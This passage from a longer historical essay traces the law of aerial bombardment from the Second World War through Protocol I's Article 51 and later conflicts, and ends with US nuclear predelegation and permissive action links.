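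The same leaders reserved for themselves the decision to use gas, and any use of it would have been obvious. Bombs, however, were lawful weapons already in daily use. The restraint concerned where crews dropped them, so commanders could loosen it one directive at a time without any single decision to abandon it.

### Hamburg and Tokyo

On the night of 27 July 1943, 729 British aircraft dropped about 1,200 tons of incendiary bombs on working-class districts of Hamburg. The weather was hot and dry, and the fires merged into one that created winds strong enough to pull people into the flames. Others suffocated in their cellars. Bogliolo Piancastelli de Siqueira puts the deaths from the whole series of raids at 40,000 to 50,000, including about 7,000 children, though some counts are nearer 37,000. Planners had spent two years testing which mixture of bombs would best burn German houses, and had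 rated Hamburg's vulnerability as outstanding.

The American air force in Europe bombed by day and said it aimed at particular factories and railways. It never said it was targeting workers. From 1943, however, its crews often bombed cities through cloud, and the results on the ground were hard to distinguish from those of British bombing.

The Americans gave up the distinction in practice over Japan. High winds and cloud had spoiled their precision raids, and in early 1945 General Curtis LeMay, the new commander in the Mariana Islands, sent his bombers in low at night with incendiaries. Planners in Washington had been studying such attacks on Japan's wooden cities since 1943, but LeMay chose the tactics himself. The first great raid, on Tokyo on the night of 9 March, killed about 100,000 people according to Bogliolo Piancastelli de Siqueira, while the Tokyo police counted about 84,000. LeMay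 justified the raid by pointing to the small workshops scattered among the houses. American aircraft burned more than sixty Japanese cities over the next five months and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs.

The total number of people killed by the bombing is uncertain. Parks collects estimates of German civilian deaths that range from about 250,000 to 635,000, and cites an official British history's count of 51,509 people killed by bombs in Britain. He also traces how other authors kept repeating a writer's early figure of 135,000 dead at Dresden in their books for decades after the writer had cut it to 25,000.

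Churchill had second thoughts after the Dresden raids of February 1945. He wrote in a memorandum that the time had come to review the bombing of cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts". His air chiefs objected, and he replaced it with a milder memorandum that left out the word "terror".

### Why no court took up the bombing

The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal listed the wanton destruction of cities as a war crime, and Hermann Göring, who had commanded the German air force, was among the defendants. However, the prosecutors brought no case about the bombing of cities as such. Telford Taylor, the American who ran the later Nuremberg trials, explained in his final report that this was because all sides had bombed cities as deliberate policy. When a prosecutor asked General Alfred Jodl, Hitler's chief of operations, how many civilians had died in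 the German raid on Belgrade, Jodl answered that it was surely only a tenth of the number killed in Dresden. The tribunal compared Allied and German conduct at sea when it sentenced Dönitz, but it avoided comparing their bombing.

There was also a less self-interested reason. In 1944 Hersch Lauterpacht, the leading British international lawyer of the time, wrote that the range of possible military objectives was so wide and indefinite that criminal courts would struggle to judge the bombing of cities. He made an exception for plain acts of terror, such as the German bombing of Rotterdam.

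At the Tokyo tribunal, the only charges connected with bombing concerned the treatment of Allied aircrew. Japan had made regulations for punishing captured airmen who bombed civilians, and had executed some of them, with or without a trial. The prosecutors charged Japanese leaders with these killings but not with Japan's own raids on Chinese cities. Radhabinod Pal, the Indian judge, dissented on every count. He found it hard to condemn Japan for making such regulations after the raids when the tribunal was applying new law to the defeated. He wrote that the real horror of air warfare was the indiscriminate bombing, not the killing of a few captured airmen. He had identified the point about bombing that his colleagues passed over, but his dissent had no legal effect, and his wish to acquit everyone, including men responsible for atrocities, has made it easier to dismiss.

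Some of the damage to the law shows in Oppenheim's *International Law*, a textbook that Lauterpacht edited and many governments' lawyers relied on. The 1944 edition described indiscriminate bombing of non-combatants as a war crime. By 1952 the book described such bombing as unlawful when "directed primarily against them for the purpose of instilling terror or for similar reasons". A government that burned a city to stop its factories could claim that this wording did not cover it. Von Bernstorff and Mensching blame the tribunals for this kind of narrowing, and for weaknesses they see in the treaty text of 1977. But Lauterpacht still insisted in 1952 that the ban on terror bombing was absolute.

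### The International Law Commission and the Geneva Conventions, 1949

The United Nations created the International Law Commission to codify international law, and at its first session in 1949 the members discussed whether to study the laws of war. Some thought the subject obsolete because the UN Charter had outlawed war. The majority feared that if they began with it, the public would think they had no confidence in the UN's ability to keep the peace. Norway had objected to the League's work on gas in 1922 for much the same reason. The Washington conference had done the work on gas outside the League, but when the Commission decided not to study the laws of war, nobody outside the UN did the work instead. Some jurists complained in print that the laws of war were in chaos.

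The Red Cross was the most likely substitute. It had prepared a convention on civilians, which became the fourth of the Geneva Conventions adopted on 12 August 1949. Article 4 defines protected people as those who find themselves "in the hands of" an enemy or occupying power. The convention therefore gives a family in an occupied town detailed rights against deportation, hostage-taking and torture, but the definition excludes a family under enemy bombing in an unoccupied city, because they are in the hands of their own government.

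The convention added little protection against bombing. Article 18 forbids attacks on civilian hospitals, and other articles let states agree on safety zones for the sick, children and some others, but nothing in the convention would have stopped the raid on Hamburg. Bogliolo Piancastelli de Siqueira writes that it added no protection against bombing, which is slightly too strong.

The omission was deliberate. Jean Pictet of the Red Cross, one of the main drafters, had wanted a resolution against "blind weapons", including atomic and carpet bombing. The head of the organisation's legal division turned it down because it might antagonise the British and Americans and lose the Red Cross the whole convention. The trade-off was defensible, given what the convention achieved for people under occupation.

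At the diplomatic conference, the Soviet delegation proposed making the extermination of civilian populations a crime, in terms broad enough to cover strategic and atomic bombing. The final version, Article 32, prohibits states from exterminating protected persons "in their hands", which excludes people bombed from the air. An American delegate said that the meeting was neither a disarmament conference nor one for rewriting the Hague rules. A UN commission on atomic energy had existed since 1946, so governments could also say that the atomic bomb was that commission's responsibility.

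The Soviet proposal was partly an attempt to embarrass the West. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August, seventeen days after the Conventions were adopted. But a clear rule would also have condemned what Britain and the United States had done and restricted what they planned to do if the Soviet army invaded Western Europe. Britain, France and the Netherlands were also fighting, or had just fought, colonial wars in which they used aircraft. The historian Geoffrey Best, whom von Bernstorff and Mensching quote, adds that Germany and Japan, the countries that had suffered most from bombing, "were unable to put their case". The formerly occupied countries of Europe could, but their delegations asked mainly for protection against occupiers.

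### The Red Cross draft rules of 1956

The Red Cross took up the subject of bombing again in the 1950s and in 1956 published draft rules meant to reduce the danger to civilians in wartime. The rules restated the ban on attacking civilians as such and addressed the questions Chamberlain had left open. Military objectives had to fall within listed categories. A commander had to call off an attack if the likely harm to civilians was out of proportion to the military advantage he expected. Article 10, on area bombardment, prohibited treating an area as a single target when it contained several military objectives some distance apart with civilians or houses in between. A crew could bomb a railway yard and an arms works on opposite sides of a town, but not everything between them.

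Article 14 went further and prohibited weapons, including those that release radioactive agents, whose harmful effects might spread beyond their users' control. Its wording would have ruled out most uses of nuclear weapons. By then NATO's plans for defending Western Europe against larger Soviet forces depended on early nuclear strikes, and in April 1957 Britain announced that it would rely on nuclear deterrence and end conscription. That October, a few weeks before the Red Cross conference met in New Delhi to consider the draft, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a rocket designed to carry a hydrogen bomb.

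The delegates in New Delhi approved the rules' aims in general terms and asked the Red Cross to send the draft to governments. That left the decision with the states whose strategy the rules threatened. A dispute over which government should represent China took up much of the conference's attention. The Red Cross circulated the text in 1958, and hardly any government replied.

Article 14 was probably the main obstacle. If the Red Cross had left it out, the nuclear powers would still have had trouble with Article 10, since a hydrogen bomb cannot hit a railway yard without destroying the town around it. But some might have discussed limits on conventional bombing if accepting those limits had not seemed to mean giving up nuclear weapons as well. The 1956 draft stayed on file in Geneva, just as Root's gas article had remained available after the 1922 treaty failed. Negotiators took up the draft's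 sentence on area bombardment again in the 1970s.

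## The 1977 ban on area bombardment and how it has fared

The Red Cross draft of 1956 came back into use because of the Vietnam War and because dozens of former colonies had become voting states. In 1977, thirty-two years after the last major raids on Japan, a version of its sentence on area bombardment became part of a treaty.

### Vietnam and the resolutions of 1965 to 1970

In October 1965, seven months after the United States began its sustained bombing of North Vietnam, the International Conference of the Red Cross met in Vienna. After the failure at New Delhi it tried something shorter than a code and adopted four principles:

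1. The right to choose means of injuring the enemy is not unlimited.
2. Nobody may attack the civilian population as such.
3. Armies must always distinguish between civilians and people taking part in the fighting.
4. The general principles of the law of war apply to nuclear weapons.

In May 1968 a human rights conference in Tehran asked the UN to take up the law of war, which the International Law Commission had declined to study in 1949. That December the General Assembly unanimously affirmed the first three Vienna principles and left out the one on nuclear weapons. Its *Basic principles for the protection of civilian populations in armed conflicts* (1970) passed by 109 votes to none, with 8 abstentions, and added a principle forbidding reprisals against civilians. These resolutions were not binding, but they made it harder for a government to reject the same principles in a treaty.

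American aircraft dropped more bombs on Vietnam and Laos than in all of the Second World War, according to von Bernstorff and Mensching. They also cite an estimate that civilians made up about 70 per cent of the casualties in Vietnam, against about half in the Second World War. These percentages are rough because many guerrillas wore no uniform and both sides had reasons to distort the count. In December 1972 American B-52s bombed targets around Hanoi and Haiphong for eleven nights to force North Vietnam back to negotiations, and North Vietnam counted about 1,600 dead. That was far fewer than at Hamburg, but the raids came while the Red Cross was preparing a new draft treaty, and newspapers covered them widely.

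About sixty states negotiated the Geneva Conventions in 1949, and more than 120 came to the conference that opened in Geneva in 1974. Many of the newcomers had recently been colonies, and some had been bombed by colonial powers. The Red Cross's 1956 draft had failed because nuclear powers could not accept it, so when the Red Cross circulated its new text in 1973, it announced that it did not intend to deal with nuclear weapons.

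### Geneva, 1974 to 1977

The conference took four years. *The 1977 Protocols*, an assessment by a Red Cross lawyer (Kosirnik 1997), contrasts this with the four months governments took in 1949, when they left bombing out of the Geneva Conventions. The rules on bombing went to Committee III, which had an Egyptian chairman and two successive American rapporteurs.

In 1974 some delegations told Committee III that the clause on area bombardment was too imprecise to guide airmen, while others thought it an important safeguard. In early 1975 a working group held more than fifty meetings on this and other articles. It returned to the paragraph on indiscriminate attacks at three stages before agreeing on a text, which the committee adopted by consensus on 14 March 1975.

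Much of the argument concerned civilians killed in attacks on other targets. The Red Cross draft prohibited attacks expected to cause civilian losses out of proportion to the military advantage. A group of socialist and newly independent states wanted to delete this test or reduce it to a plain ban on such losses. As von Bernstorff and Mensching recount, the Hungarian delegate objected that it compared things that could not be compared. Sweden, Finland and Norway proposed to allow incidental deaths only in the immediate vicinity of the target. The Red Cross representative defended the draft, recalling the unratified rules of 1923 and remarking that "a good text was useless if it went unsigned". The final text kept the test.

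The full conference voted on 26 May 1977. Turkey asked for a separate vote on each paragraph and lost by 36 to 19, with 34 abstentions. France then demanded a roll call on the whole article, which became Article 51 of the final treaty. The article passed by 77 votes to 1, with 16 abstentions, and France cast the only vote against. The United States, Vietnam, Britain, the Soviet Union, Israel, Egypt, Iran and Iraq all voted for it.

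The French delegate accepted the principle of protecting civilians but said the article would hamper a country defending itself against invasion. He argued that in an industrial city or a forest, nobody could tell where one military objective ended and the next began. He also thought the rule against using civilians as shields would in practice keep soldiers out of towns they had to defend. Finally, he objected that a state whose people were being killed in large numbers would have no means of reply. France's nuclear strategy at the time rested on a threat to Soviet cities, which may be why he raised this last objection.

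Several abstaining states shared the worry about defence. Italy said that densely populated countries could not keep their armies away from civilians, and Afghanistan doubted that the paragraphs on indiscriminate attacks were technically workable. Poland, which had lost about six million citizens in the Second World War, gave the strongest speech for the article. Its delegate said that reprisals often fell on the most innocent and led to counter-reprisals that became harder to stop.

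### What Article 51(5)(a) forbids

Article 51 bans both attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, if the weapon or method cannot be directed at one, or if its effects cannot be limited as the treaty requires. Paragraph 5 adds two cases that always count as indiscriminate, and sub-paragraph (a) covers one of them, area bombardment.

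- "Bombardment by any methods or means" covers artillery, rockets and missiles as well as aircraft. Committee III excluded only direct fire from small arms. It left out the phrase "carpet bombing" because naming it might have suggested that smaller bombardments were allowed.
- "Treats as a single military objective" concerns how the attacker plans and aims. A crew that aims at a bridge and hits a street has not done this, although it may have broken another rule.
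- "Clearly separated and distinct" replaced the words "at some distance from each other" in the Red Cross draft. The American delegation explained in 1975 that it understood the phrase to mean a significant distance, large enough for an attacker to strike each objective separately. The treaty gives no number of metres.
- "City, town, village or other area containing a similar concentration" extends the ban to places such as refugee camps. The concentration may be of civilians "or civilian objects", so a town keeps this protection after its inhabitants have fled. An army spread across open desert does not have it.

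Article 52 defines a military objective as something that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a "definite" advantage at the time. The working group chose that word after rejecting seven others, including "clear", "direct" and "substantial". When in doubt about a building such as a house or school, the attacker must presume that it is civilian. Committee III refused to make an exception for houses near the front line.

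Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands recorded their view that an area of land can itself be a military objective. The land must offer a definite advantage because of its location or for some other military reason, as a mountain pass does when an army must go through it. Without this requirement, commanders could have justified area bombardment by designating whole residential districts as military objectives.

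### A town with three depots

Suppose a town, Orvel, covers a strip three kilometres long and one kilometre wide. The defending army keeps ammunition in three depots, one at each end and one in the middle, with houses and shops between them. Each depot covers one hectare, so together they occupy 1 per cent of the town.

An enemy air commander who orders his bombers to cover the whole strip breaks Article 51(5)(a), even though all three depots are lawful targets, he destroys them, and most residents left the week before. But he may send three separate formations on the same night, each aiming at one depot, because the rule does not depend on how many targets a town contains.

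Now suppose the army has moved all its ammunition into three sheds twenty metres apart in one railway yard. The sheds are no longer clearly separated, so the commander may treat the yard as one target. If a school is next to the yard, he must still consider the children under the rules on proportionality and precautions.

The difficult case is three depots 250 metres apart with a row of houses between each pair. A pilot with guided bombs that usually land within ten metres can attack the depots one at a time. A pilot with old unguided bombs may not be able to, and most RAF crews in 1941 would have been in his position. On the American interpretation, the second pilot could argue that for him the depots are a single target, which would give the less accurate air force more freedom to bomb houses. The general definition of indiscriminate attacks largely rules out this argument, because it forbids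 a method that cannot be directed at a specific objective. If the second pilot cannot hit one depot without bombing the whole neighbourhood, he should not attack until he has better weapons.

The 1977 ban does not specify a distance, and judges have not set one. In 2011 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly for shelling towns as if the towns themselves were military targets. The tribunal had treated shells that fell more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of unlawful attack. The appeal judges found no basis for the 200-metre standard and acquitted him in 2012, by three votes to two.

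### Proportionality, precautions and reprisals

Under Article 51(5)(b), an attack is also indiscriminate if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The commander has to make this judgement before he attacks. If he reasonably expects an attack on the Orvel railway yard to kill two people, and it kills thirty because a bus has unexpectedly stopped outside, the deaths do not by themselves prove a breach, though they may if he knew about the bus.

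As the Hungarian delegate had complained, ammunition and lives have no common measure. Britain and the Netherlands stated that the military advantage to be weighed was that of the attack as a whole, not of its separate parts. This makes sense when a raid on one bridge only helps if other crews destroy three more. It also lets a commander weigh the deaths at one small target against the expected gain from a large operation. Britain added that commanders must base their decisions on the information they have at the time.

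Under Article 57, an attacker must first do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians. He must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive, and he must warn the inhabitants unless circumstances prevent it. If two targets offer a similar advantage, he must choose the one that endangers fewer civilians. Committee III took "feasible" to mean "practicable or practically possible". A well-equipped air force therefore has to do more than a poor one, because it can see more and aim better. India made much the same point when it joined the consensus on the basic duty of distinction.

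The defender also has duties, which include keeping military objectives out of densely populated areas as far as feasible and not using civilians as shields. If the defender uses civilians as shields anyway, the attacker must still follow the rules on proportionality and precautions.

Article 51(6) prohibits reprisals against civilians, which removes the excuse of retaliation that Britain and Germany had used for escalating in 1940. Iran and Iraq both voted for Article 51 in 1977, but neither had ratified the treaty, and from 1984, during the Iran-Iraq War, each used the same excuse to attack the other's cities. The UN Secretary-General arranged a truce on civilian targets in June 1984, but the attacks resumed about nine months later.

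### Nuclear weapons and the American refusal

The United States signed the Protocol on 12 December 1977 and appeared likely to join it. The Department of Defense's *Protocols I and II* (1977), a file prepared before the signing, includes a State Department memorandum that found nothing in the treaty unacceptable. The memorandum recommended a formal understanding that the new rules "do not regulate or prohibit the use of nuclear weapons". Britain and France had taken the same position throughout the conference. A study by NATO's military committee had found the Protocol acceptable if it bound all the allies alike and did not cover nuclear weapons.

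The Department of Defense also suggested keeping a right of reprisal against enemy civilians in case of "massive and continuing attacks" on American ones. State Department officials agreed that the ban on reprisals was unrealistic but opposed the reservation. They argued that other governments would read it as a plan to bomb civilians, and that it would be especially hard for the United States to explain when it had just exempted its nuclear weapons.

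In 1987 President Reagan asked the Senate to approve the companion treaty on civil wars but refused to submit Protocol I. The ban on area bombardment had little to do with his refusal. His military advisers had found many faults in the protocol, and the ban on reprisals was a sensitive point, but Kosirnik judges that the most important objections were political. The first article of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* extends the rules for wars between states to peoples fighting "colonial domination", "alien occupation" and "racist regimes". Other provisions gave some guerrillas the status of soldiers, which the administration thought would benefit terrorists.

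Britain joined in 1998 and France in 2001, and both declared that the treaty's new rules did not apply to nuclear weapons. Britain also kept a limited right of reprisal, with its own approval rule. If an enemy deliberately attacks British civilians and continues after a formal warning, ministers at the highest level may authorise measures that Article 51 would otherwise forbid. France said the article would not stop it from protecting its people against grave and deliberate violations. Mexico and East Germany had argued in 1977 that such reservations would defeat the treaty's purpose.

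The treaty had 148 members by October 1997, according to Kosirnik, and has about 174 today. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are still not members. A 2005 Red Cross study of customary law lists the ban on area bombardment as binding on every state, in civil wars as well as wars between states. The exception for nuclear weapons has proved more durable. The governments that own them hold that Article 51(5)(a) does not cover their use, the most destructive form of area bombardment. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the principle of distinction applies to nuclear weapons as it does to all others, but the judges could not agree on whether a state might lawfully use them when its survival was at stake.

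### What the treaty restored

Admirers of the Protocol say that it restored distinction and outlawed what air forces did between 1942 and 1945. Kosirnik ranks its rules on the conduct of hostilities among the three major developments in the law since the Second World War. Von Bernstorff and Mensching see it as the downfall of distinction. They argue that the great powers used the negotiations to make their own practices lawful, and that the ban on reprisals was the only real progress. Chris Jochnick and Roger Normand had made a similar argument in *The Legitimation of Violence* (1994), a critical history of the laws of war. They held that governments had repeatedly written these laws to accommodate military needs, so the law made violence more respectable and did little to prevent it.

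Article 51 would clearly forbid the British directive of February 1942, which sent bombers against cities to break the morale of their workers. The article prohibits attacks aimed at civilians, and it also prohibits treating a city as a single target.

The ban is harder to apply to Tokyo, because a lawyer for LeMay could argue that the workshops among the houses lay too close together to be "clearly separated". But each workshop would still have to be a military objective, and the attacker would have to aim at specific workshops without presuming that every house contained a lathe. The civilian deaths expected also could not be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. It is difficult to see how the raid of 9 March could meet all of these conditions.

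The critics object to the sentence that prohibits violence whose "primary purpose" is to spread terror. Von Bernstorff and Mensching argue that the qualifier makes morale bombing lawful so long as a commander can name a military target. They seem to misread the text. The sentence before it forbids attacks on civilians for any purpose, and Committee III explained that the prohibition left out incidental terror only when the attack was otherwise lawful. The Yugoslavia tribunal applied the prohibition to the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, whose troops had shelled and sniped at people in Sarajevo. His appeal judges held in 2006 that terror could be the primary purpose even if he had other aims, and sentenced him to life imprisonment. The Nuremberg tribunal had not addressed bombing, and the critics had thought courts would not enforce limits on it.

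Their case on proportionality is stronger. Read literally, the Hague rules protected even a factory in an undefended town, and the 1923 draft protected some factories far behind the front. The 1977 treaty allows an attack on any arms factory as long as the number of people killed nearby is not excessive.

How much the 1977 Protocol gave away depends on what the older rules had secured. The 1923 draft never became a treaty, and governments had bombed factories in undefended towns since the First World War. The drafts of 1923 and 1956 had also both contained a balancing test. The Protocol is therefore weaker than the best earlier text but stronger than any limit on bombing that states had accepted as a treaty. It restored the ban on area bombardment fairly well. For people who live next to a military target, it replaced an old promise that few air forces had kept with a balancing test applied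 by the attacker.

### The bombing of cities since 1991

During the Gulf War of 1991, none of the United States, Britain, France and Iraq was a party to the Protocol. The American-led coalition dropped about 88,500 tons of bombs, fewer than one in ten of them guided, and estimates of the Iraqi civilians they killed directly run from about 2,300 to 3,500. B-52s bombed whole areas of desert where Iraqi troops had dug in, but the coalition did not bomb Baghdad that way. When Iraq parked two fighters beside the ancient temple at Ur, American planners chose not to attack them. The Pentagon later said it had wanted to protect the site, and that the aircraft were useless without a runway. The law and convenience both favored leaving the aircraft alone, so this case cannot show which was decisive.

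The coalition also destroyed most of Iraq's electricity supply, which stopped water pumps and sewage works. The American demographer Beth Daponte attributed more than 100,000 deaths to the war's later effects on health, though these are hard to separate from the effects of sanctions. Normand and Jochnick stressed this campaign in a companion article, and it does support their argument, because every power station was a separate target and the treaty does not specify whether a commander must count people who die of dysentery months later.

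NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999 followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths in 78 days. The American general in charge of the air campaign said openly that he hoped power cuts and broken bridges would turn Serbs against their president. The Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutors reviewed the bombing and decided not to open an investigation.

Russia was a party to Protocol I when its forces wrecked the Chechen capital, Grozny, in the winter of 1994–95 and again five years later, but the treaty did not apply because the war was inside Russia. The companion treaty for civil wars forbade attacks on civilians, but in the last weeks of the conference negotiators had removed most of its detailed rules on fighting. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless ruled in 2005 that Russia had violated the right to life by dropping heavy unguided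 bombs on the Chechen village of Katyr-Yurt. Later, Syrian government aircraft bombed opposition districts of Aleppo for years with barrels of explosive that could hardly be aimed at anything smaller than a neighbourhood.

The ban can do little when a campaign consists of many separate strikes, as in Raqqa, a Syrian city held by the Islamic State group. Between June and October 2017, American, British and French aircraft and American artillery helped local forces take the city. Amnesty International and the monitoring group Airwars attributed more than 1,600 civilian deaths to the coalition, and the UN judged about 80 per cent of the city uninhabitable. The coalition said it had picked its targets one by one. Article 51(5)(a) prohibits a commander from treating Raqqa as one target, but it does not limit how many targets he may attack there. Proportionality is judged for each attack, so many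 separate attacks can together destroy a city without any single decision to do so.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the treaty's largest test in a war between two members. In Mariupol, Human Rights Watch and two partner groups estimated at least 8,000 deaths from fighting and other war-related causes, and found damage to 93 per cent of the high-rise apartment buildings in the central districts they examined. Russia has also bombed Ukraine's electricity system each winter. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officers and officials over those strikes, on charges that included excessive harm to civilians, but none of the four is in custody.

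Israel says it has attacked Hamas fighters and tunnels beneath and among civilian buildings in Gaza. By late 2025 the territory's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead, without separating fighters from civilians. Where military positions lie under block after block, the words "clearly separated" restrain an attacker less, and the dispute is more about proportionality and the looser limits on approving strikes that Israel adopted in October 2023. The 2026 strike on Minab, in Iran, raised a different problem, how an attacker checks its target, which Article 57 covers.

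Since 1977, the American and British air forces, which carried out the great raids of 1943–45, have not openly bombed a whole city as one target. This counts as a restoration of restraint in their conduct, though it is partly due to more accurate weapons. About two thirds of the bombs dropped on Iraq in 2003 were guided, and an air force that can hit a depot does not need to burn the surrounding town to destroy it. Russia and Syria had less accurate weapons, or used accurate ones less, and they observed the ban much less.

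### Whether states that sign obey

Two statistical studies tested whether the laws of war had an effect across many conflicts, and reached different answers. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco (2006), in *Covenants without the Sword*, estimated how many enemy civilians each side intentionally killed in all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. States that had signed the Hague or Geneva treaties killed no fewer than states that had not, even when the signatories were democracies or both sides had signed. The kind of war mattered much more, and states killed more civilians in long wars, in wars of attrition, against guerrillas, and when they wanted to take territory.

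James Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, graded how well each side followed the rules in twentieth-century wars between states, up to the Gulf War of 1991, with separate scores for subjects such as bombing, gas, prisoners and the treatment of civilians. A state's conduct depended heavily on its enemy's, most of all when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies behaved better if they had ratified, but ratification made little difference for other governments. The rules on gas were among the best followed, and those on civilians were the worst followed. Morrow's explanation is that a government can keep control of gas, whereas any soldier with a rifle can kill a civilian, and the enemy cannot easily tell whether the soldier had orders.

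The two findings can both be true, because Valentino and his colleagues asked whether signing reduces one kind of killing on average, while Morrow asked when signing changes how two enemies respond to each other. Neither could observe how a signatory would have behaved without the treaty. Governments that intend to obey may also be more likely to ratify, which would make the treaties look more effective than they are.

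Both studies are thin evidence on Article 51. Most of their wars ended before 1977, and the two world wars account for a large share of the cases. Valentino and his colleagues counted only intentional killing, so they left out the incidental deaths that the proportionality rule governs. Both studies also excluded civil wars, so they don't cover Grozny or Aleppo. If Morrow is right about reciprocity, people in such cities had less protection than most, since nobody on their side could bomb Moscow or Damascus in return.

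## Approval rules that governments loosened and tightened, 1957 to 2025

On 22 May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower secretly authorised some of his senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him. He did not need a conference, ratification or a vote in Congress to give this permission, and a later president could narrow or cancel it just as easily.

### Advance authority to use nuclear weapons

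Under President Harry Truman, only the president could decide to use an atomic bomb, and at first a civilian agency, not the armed forces, held the bombs. *NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"*, a 1956 Eisenhower government paper cited in *The President and the Bomb*, left the decision with the president but allowed him to give permission in advance. Eisenhower did so that year for air defence, so that American forces could fire nuclear weapons at incoming bombers.

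Much of what is known about the broader authority that followed comes from papers that the National Security Archive, a private research institute in Washington, obtained through years of appeals. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, explains that Eisenhower wanted commanders to be able to respond quickly if an attack left no time or means to consult him. The detailed instructions, which were not finished until late 1959, went to the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, and of the European and Atlantic commands, among others. A commander could act alone only in listed emergencies, such as a nuclear attack on the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad. This permission lapsed as soon as the commander could reach the president or a successor.

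The assault abroad could be conventional. If Soviet-led armies had overrun the American troops in West Germany with tanks, and the American commander in Europe had been unable to contact Washington, he could have used nuclear weapons first. NATO's plans in those years assumed early nuclear use.

Eisenhower reviewed the drafts himself. In June 1958 he objected that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven officers to read the instructions. His Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, feared that the allies would find out and try to restrict American weapons or expel American troops. Eisenhower also insisted that commanders should not pass the authority down without his approval. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the Pentagon, later wrote that Admiral Harry Felt had passed it down anyway in the Pacific, because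 Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of most days. If Ellsberg was right, at least one commander was exceeding the limits on the exception almost from the start.

Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the instructions. In the 1964 election campaign the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, said commanders had this kind of authority, and Johnson denied it. Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson let the denial stand. The next day Bundy summarised the instructions for him in a memorandum that the National Security Archive has published. Commanders had most freedom in the upper atmosphere and on the high seas, where they could decide that a call to the president would take too long. If Soviet forces attacked Americans overseas, a commander had to make every effort to reach the president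 that was consistent with saving his own forces. If he failed, he could strike the attackers but not the Soviet Union itself, unless the United States was also under attack.

By 1968 Johnson's advisers worried that the instructions could turn a small attack into a world war. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting With the President* (1968) records Clark Clifford, the Secretary of Defense, telling Johnson on 14 October that the standing orders required a full nuclear response to an attack, against both the Soviet Union and China, if the president was dead or missing. Clifford recommended that commanders respond against one country or the other, be able to limit the response, and answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The service chiefs at the meeting agreed, and Johnson approved the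 change the next day.

It is unclear how the orders Clifford described fit the more cautious ones that Bundy had summarised in 1964, and censors have blacked out most of the released text. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, connects the change to the Soviet Union's growing ability to destroy the United States in return, and to NATO's 1967 move away from automatic nuclear retaliation. Nobody outside the government pressed for the change, since the public did not learn of the instructions until the 1980s. The generals and admirals who might have defended their own authority supported the narrower version.

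This change restored only part of Truman's rule, because commanders could still act without a president in some cases. The public record does not show whether Richard Nixon, who took office three months later, kept the change. In 1998 unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some advance authority still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

### Locks on the weapons

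Another worry was control of American weapons on allied airfields. Inspectors visiting NATO bases around 1960 found aircraft in Germany and Turkey loaded with working nuclear bombs, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine, according to a history of the locks published by Columbia University. One sentry told the inspectors he would shoot the pilot if the plane took off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

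According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy wondered whether these arrangements were legal, and stopped sending the allies weapons until there were plans to lock them. On 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, he ordered coded locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those held by American forces. Engineers called the locks permissive action links. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had offered five versions of the programme, and Kennedy chose the largest, which Wiesner expected to cost about $23 million and to finish in August 1964.

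The main type was an electromechanical switch inside the warhead, which kept the weapon from working until someone entered the right number. Some bombs received a simpler combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Wiesner thought the locks would probably be decisive against a single deranged soldier, and would deter troops from firing without orders in a crisis. He did not think they could fully protect a weapon from an organised group that seized it. (Later designs disable the weapon if someone enters too many wrong codes or tries to get around the lock.)

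Wiesner also pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. If the president released it to the American officer guarding the weapon, control would return to what it had been before the locks. A lock therefore enforces an approval rule only if someone above that officer keeps the code.

The armed forces long resisted the locks on nuclear weapons. They accepted them partly because locked weapons could be spread out more safely, and spreading them out made them harder for an enemy to destroy or capture. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the Secretary of Defense learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons still had no locks, and installing them took two more years.

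Locks for Minuteman, the main land-based missile in the United States, took even longer. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision until engineers had studied whether locks were feasible. Launch crews later set an unlocking code on a panel, but Blair (2015), who had served in one of those crews, wrote that until 1977 the code was always eight zeros and every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a missile. Blair responded by citing its 1973 manual, which told crews to keep the switches at 00000000. The manual and an official history of 1977 support his main point, that crews had needed no code from outside. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, adds that this panel controlled the launching system and was not one of the locks inside the weapons.

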